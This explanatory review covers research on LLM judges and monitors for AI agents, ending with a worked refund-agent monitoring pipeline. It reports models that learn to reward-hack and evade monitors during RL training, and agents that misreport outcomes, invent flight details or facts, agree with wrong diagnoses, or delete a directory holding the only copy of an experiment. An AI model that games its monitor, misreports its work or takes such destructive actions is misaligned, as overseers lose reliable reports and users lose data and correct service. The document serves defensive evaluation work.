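A judge that detects cheating in finished runs may stop working when its verdicts become part of the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding tasks that contained a deliberate loophole. A monitor penalised runs that looked like reward hacking. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

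With either monitor, most of the training runs still ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones that gave the correct answer except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. The artificial monitors worked as well or better, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. With the monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, cheating received an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for honest attempts.

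Four language-model judges had similar accuracy before training, but training against them produced different results. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B. A second judge may not help much as a check, because judges not used in the training also became less accurate. In runs where Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three such judges fell by 30% to 34%.

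Heavier penalties reduced cheating but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. Under the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended with a model that produced almost no correct answers. Easier problems also reduced cheating, because honest work on them earned more reward. Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on easier ones.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, used a stronger judge, included easier problems, and dropped the runs a probe flagged instead of penalising them. In medical chat, where the loophole rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, cheating fell by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biography writing, where the loophole rewarded invented details, the improved judge cut cheating by 86 points, while the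 improved probe cut it by only 9. All these results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about.

Developers usually don't know where the loopholes are, and a rising reward doesn't reveal them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what developers can observe during such training is, in general, not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts. They propose auditing some of the responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the training. In their experiments, partial audits reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct responses. For an agent trained on a judge's verdicts, the audit could be a state check on a random sample of runs.

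## Judges as diagnostics: what they find and when they may decide

A state check can't detect mistakes that leave no trace in the final state. Suppose the support agent refunds the $40 for the kettle but tells the customer that she can return anything within 90 days, when the shop allows 30. The database is correct, so only someone who reads the conversation would notice the mistake, and a busy shop has far more conversations than its staff can read. Judges can read them instead, and have already proved useful for exposing verifier errors and catching coding agents that cheat.

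### Correct results, broken procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state but breaks procedure on the way. They ran three agents on the retail and airline tasks of tau-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then judged the runs, using the full transcript, the policy and the benchmark's information about the correct outcome. Its questions included these six:

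- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did the agent describe the policy accurately?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

For each failure, the judge had to identify the turn where it happened. Cao and colleagues then recalculated the success rates, counting a run as a success only if it passed the benchmark's own check and all six questions.

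| Agent | Retail, benchmark | Retail, with procedure | Airline, benchmark | Airline, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi on the benchmark's score but fell behind when procedure was also counted. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common breach was taking actions that the policy forbade, while Mistral's was getting data wrong, for example by inventing flight details or miscalculating a refund. A developer can act on this information, which a success rate alone doesn't provide.

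Human reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen assessments by the judge, or 89.3%. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt successes and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. Some of the false alarms were quibbles over wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. The reviewers also found a flaw in the benchmark that let agents pass by accident. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry out the action.

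The review of the 131 runs shows how often the judge was right when it flagged a breach, but not how many breaches it missed. The published rates imply that the judge cleared about 165 other successful airline runs, which the review didn't cover. The reviewers also knew which runs the judge had flagged, which could have influenced them. GPT-5 judged its own runs along with the others. One misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as a forbidden payment does, so the 58% is GPT-5's success rate under a zero-tolerance standard, and a shop might reasonably choose a more lenient one.

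Im's results on policy compliance were much worse, and no judge did better than answering "compliant" every time. The two studies measured different things, since Im compared verdicts on all kinds of runs, while Cao and colleagues mostly checked accusations. Cao and colleagues' judge was also given the correct outcome and answered several specific questions instead of one broad one, which probably helped.

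### Side effects and unsupported answers

An agent can also do damage unrelated to its task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

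Judges may be poor at finding such damage. Lù and colleagues, whose annotators also marked side effects such as unrequested purchases, published detailed results on detecting them for one small judge, GPT-4o mini. They tested it with four different inputs, and about 7% of its flags were correct with each.

The published figures are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) having side effects. If that is right, a reviewer who read only the flagged runs would have found side effects hardly more often than one who picked runs at random. When the judge had a text outline of the last page, it caught 71% of the side effects but flagged about 64% of all runs. It answered the question about side effects together with two others, and it could read the agent's actions but never saw the earlier pages. A newer model with a separate question and fuller evidence might do much better.

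Judges have done better at noticing that an agent never looked something up. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 tasks for live English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed the facts that an agent must see on the screen to justify its answer. In one task, a user with no technical background wants a beginner's certificate in data analytics from the course site Coursera. The agent waited on the home page for ten seconds, then recommended a Google course and described its curriculum and suitability for beginners without ever opening the course's page.

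Their judge works in three steps:

1. It extracts the text and visual details from the run's screenshots.
2. It matches these details to the required facts and to the claims in the agent's answer.
3. It decides which facts the agent saw and which claims the screenshots support.

On 126 runs, the judge agreed with people 91.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. Agreement was 89% to 97%, depending on run length, when the judge worked from extracted evidence, and 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the screenshots.

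People and judges almost never disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task. Most disagreements were about evidence, especially on tasks that depended on pictures. In one case, the extraction step left out details visible in a product photo, so the later steps had no evidence for a correct claim. In another, a person accepted an answer based on search results, but the judge required the agent to have opened the city's alerts page.

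The near-perfect agreement on task completion is weaker evidence for judges than it seems, because *EVIDENT* counts a task as completed if the answer is useful and complete, even if nothing on the screen supports it. The Coursera answer met that standard. People and judges therefore agreed on whether an answer looked right, which judges could already assess well in chat.

The agent built on Gemini completed 83.2% of the tasks by that standard, but the evidence questions showed that it completed only 48.6% with all the required evidence and no unsupported claims. The judge found 27 runs in which this agent had completed the task without the required evidence, and three reviewers unanimously confirmed 25 of them. Some of those answers may still be true, since a model can recommend a suitable course from memory, so the flag shows only that the agent didn't check.

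### Finding the step where a run failed

A developer who knows that a run failed still has to find where it went wrong, which is tedious by hand because runs can have up to 200 steps. Rahman and colleagues tested whether judges could find an agent's first mistake, defined as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed fairly well on which step contained the mistake, with a kappa of 0.73.

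Six leading models then tried to find the same steps. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. That is far better than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time on a 30-step run, but a developer who trusted the judge would usually start at the wrong step. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on labelled steps, did better than all six, including on scientific tasks, which it hadn't seen in training.

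Part of the difficulty is deciding which step counts as the failing one. Suppose the support agent misreads the returns policy at step 4 and ends the conversation without a refund at step 12. One annotator might label step 4 and another step 12. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4o was worse at identifying the failing step than a rule that always picks the last step, because GPT-4o tended to choose an early cause while the benchmark labelled the step where the agent gave up. Telling GPT-4o about this convention raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another, but the rule still did better on both.

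High scores can mislead too, because details of the text sometimes reveal which step the benchmark has labelled. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) therefore also measures a judge's accuracy on only the runs where these details point to the wrong step. For now, it is reasonable to use a judge's answer to choose where to start reading a run, but the answer is poor evidence of why an agent fails.

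### Letting a judge decide some of the runs

A judge that is unreliable overall may still be reliable on the runs where its confidence is highest. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide evaluation between a judge and people. The judge estimates the probability that each run succeeded. Runs with estimates below a lower threshold count as failures, those above an upper threshold count as successes, and people review the rest.

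The thresholds have to keep the judge's errors within a budget, for example at most 10% of the runs it decides. Gan and colleagues set the lower threshold as follows:

1. They collect runs with known outcomes on a set of calibration tasks and fix a list of 40 candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, the software draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the attempts at a task together. It then calculates what share of the runs below the threshold had really succeeded.
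3. It repeats the draw many times. A threshold qualifies only if the error stays within the budget in almost every draw. The total risk of a wrong guarantee is 5%, and the 40 candidates share it, so each one has to meet a much stricter limit.
4. Among the thresholds that qualify, the software picks the one that lets the judge decide the most runs.

With a 10% budget, a small judge trained for the purpose could decide 29.7% of runs on tau2-bench and 58.5% of the web runs labelled by Lù and colleagues. On held-out tasks, 1.2% and 2.7% of these decisions, respectively, were wrong.

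All of these decisions were verdicts of failure. At a 10% budget, the method never let a judge declare a success on any of the seven datasets. The judge can therefore clear away the obvious failures, but people still have to check every run that might have succeeded. This helps less as agents improve. Gan and colleagues found that the share of runs a judge can decide is roughly

1.08 × (1 − success rate) × (2 × AUROC − 1) − 0.05

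where AUROC is the judge's score before any training. For a judge with an AUROC of 0.9, this gives 38% of runs if the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 4% if it succeeds 90% of the time. The formula rests on just seven datasets, so it is only a rough guide.

The method draws whole tasks because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. If each task has m attempts and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then n runs are worth about

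n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. One of the web datasets had 512 runs on 32 tasks, or 16 per task, with a correlation of 0.8. Those 512 runs were worth only about 39.

A standard method that treats every run as independent let a judge decide 98% of the runs in that dataset with a 20% error budget. Only 16% of the runs had succeeded, so the judge could mark nearly every run as failed and stay within the budget on this set of tasks. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks, the error exceeded the budget in 17.5% of draws, although the method is supposed to limit this to 5%. A few more easy tasks in a draw would be enough to exceed it. The standard method worked in their simulations, so the evidence against it comes from one real dataset. But sampling whole tasks let judges decide roughly as many runs, so there is little reason to risk using the standard method.

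A guarantee for one kind of task doesn't carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol could decide 70% of the web runs but none of the tau2-bench runs. Rescaling its confidence wouldn't help, because the method uses only a judge's ranking of the runs. On a large set of coding runs whose outcome depended on hidden tests, the judge ranked them little better than chance and could decide none.

### Fitting a rubric to known outcomes

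Training a judge takes many labelled runs. A less demanding option is to keep the model as it is and improve its instructions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called RubricForge. It starts from a generic rubric and has the judge score runs whose outcomes are known from state checks. The model then reads the runs it misjudged, together with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. After many rounds, the system keeps the rubric that agrees best with the outcomes of a second set of runs.

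On tau-bench, the final rubric had five criteria, including that the agent must look up the order, carry out the request with the customer's explicit confirmation and call its tools without errors. Of the 62 runs in the test set, 52 had failed. The judge passed nine of these failed runs when using the generic rubric and six when using the final rubric. In one of the three runs it caught only with the final rubric, the booking tool returned the message "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through.

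The drop from nine false passes to six is a third, not the roughly half that Quinn and colleagues describe, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful runs. On WebShop's shopping tasks, the new rubric reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failed runs. The same small model served as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might gain more or less from the new rubric.

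A rubric with named criteria should at least make verdicts easier to check, since a reviewer can see which criterion the run failed. The stated reason may still be wrong. For the failed booking, the main criterion the judge cited was customer authentication, but the problem was the payment. This evidence for fitting a rubric to known outcomes is weak, though the idea is sensible.

### Conditions for relying on a judge

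The first step is to choose the question the judge will answer. Li found that one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores. The habit may be a real fault, but a score meant to measure success shouldn't depend on it. A question such as "Did the agent state the return period correctly?" leaves less room for such penalties than "Did the agent handle the request well?"

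The judge must also receive the evidence it needs to decide. For example, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out that when an agent works in patients' health records, a judge that reads only the final answer can't tell that the agent skipped a step. To catch a payment that fails later, the judge needs access to the payment records, or someone should write a state check.

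People should then label a random sample of the agent's own runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Results from another domain can't replace these labels, as GPT-5.6 Sol's web and tau2-bench results show. The sample must include runs that the judge didn't flag, because only those reveal what it misses.

Evaluators should report both false positives and false negatives, since either figure can look good by itself. Cao and colleagues' judge had high precision, but the number of misses is unknown. RubricForge accepted few of the failed runs, but it also rejected most of the successful ones. Lù and colleagues' small judge caught most side effects by flagging most runs.

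When a problem is rare, many flags for it will be false alarms, so a person should review a flagged run before anyone acts on it. A judge can decide without review only when a method like Gan and colleagues' has bounded the judge's errors for that kind of verdict.

Evaluators have to repeat these measurements when the agent or the judge changes. Some monitoring systems regularly have the judge rescore a fixed set of labelled runs. Li points out that this detects changes in the judge, but not whether a new agent's runs mislead the judge more often, because the fixed set contains none of those runs.

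### A monitoring pipeline for a refund agent

Suppose a shop wants to monitor its refund agent. The numbers here are invented.

1. A day after each conversation, a program works out from the order and the returns policy what refund was due, and compares this with the payment system. The delay gives payments that were "accepted" time to fail. This check decides whether the refund was correct. Cases that a program can't assess, such as whether a photo shows real damage, go to staff.
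2. For the runs with a correct refund, a judge reads the whole conversation, the tool results and the policy. It answers one question: did the agent tell the customer anything false about the policy? If so, it must quote the agent's sentence and the rule that the sentence contradicts.
3. Staff read every flagged run and a random sample of 300 unflagged ones. The two kinds are mixed together, and the verdicts stay hidden until staff have recorded their own.

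Suppose 10,000 runs pass the refund check in a week, and the agent misstated the policy in 5% of them. The judge catches 80% of the runs with misstatements and wrongly flags 4% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy misstated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Policy stated correctly | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| Total | 780 | 9,220 | 10,000 |

Nearly half the flags are false alarms, so the shop would overstate the problem if it reported that 7.8% of conversations contained a false statement. Staff find false statements in 400 of the flagged conversations and would expect to find them in about three of the 300 sampled from the unflagged ones. That 1% rate suggests about 92 more among all 9,220 unflagged conversations, for a total of 492. Because the estimate depends on so few cases, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 420 to 670.

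Staff read 1,080 conversations in all. If they had read 1,080 at random instead, they would have found about 54 misstatements, and the interval would have run from about 370 to 630. The judge therefore hardly improved the estimate of how often the agent misstates the policy, but it found 400 customers whom the shop can now write to, compared with about 54 from a random sample.

The judge shouldn't close any of these cases alone. Gan and colleagues' formula suggests that it would have almost nothing to decide if it were judging overall success instead and the agent succeeded 95% of the time. Before a release, the shop might test a new agent on difficult requests that the agent fails half the time. The judge could perhaps decide a third of those runs, after the shop had calibrated it on enough separate tasks.

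When the shop updates its agent, the 80% and 4% rates no longer apply. Staff could read 1,000 unflagged runs a week instead of 300 until they have measured the new rates. If the shop changes the judge or its prompt, it can first run the old and new versions on conversations that staff have already labelled, then check the new version on current runs. A change in the returns policy also requires new labels, because a statement that was true under the old policy may now be false.

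The shop could also use a simple text classifier, trained on earlier false claims of success, to suggest which conversations in the queue staff should read first. If the judge or a customer reports a wrong refund that the program had passed, staff should examine the program as well as the run. The shop should not train the agent on the judge's verdicts, because the agent could learn to evade the judge.
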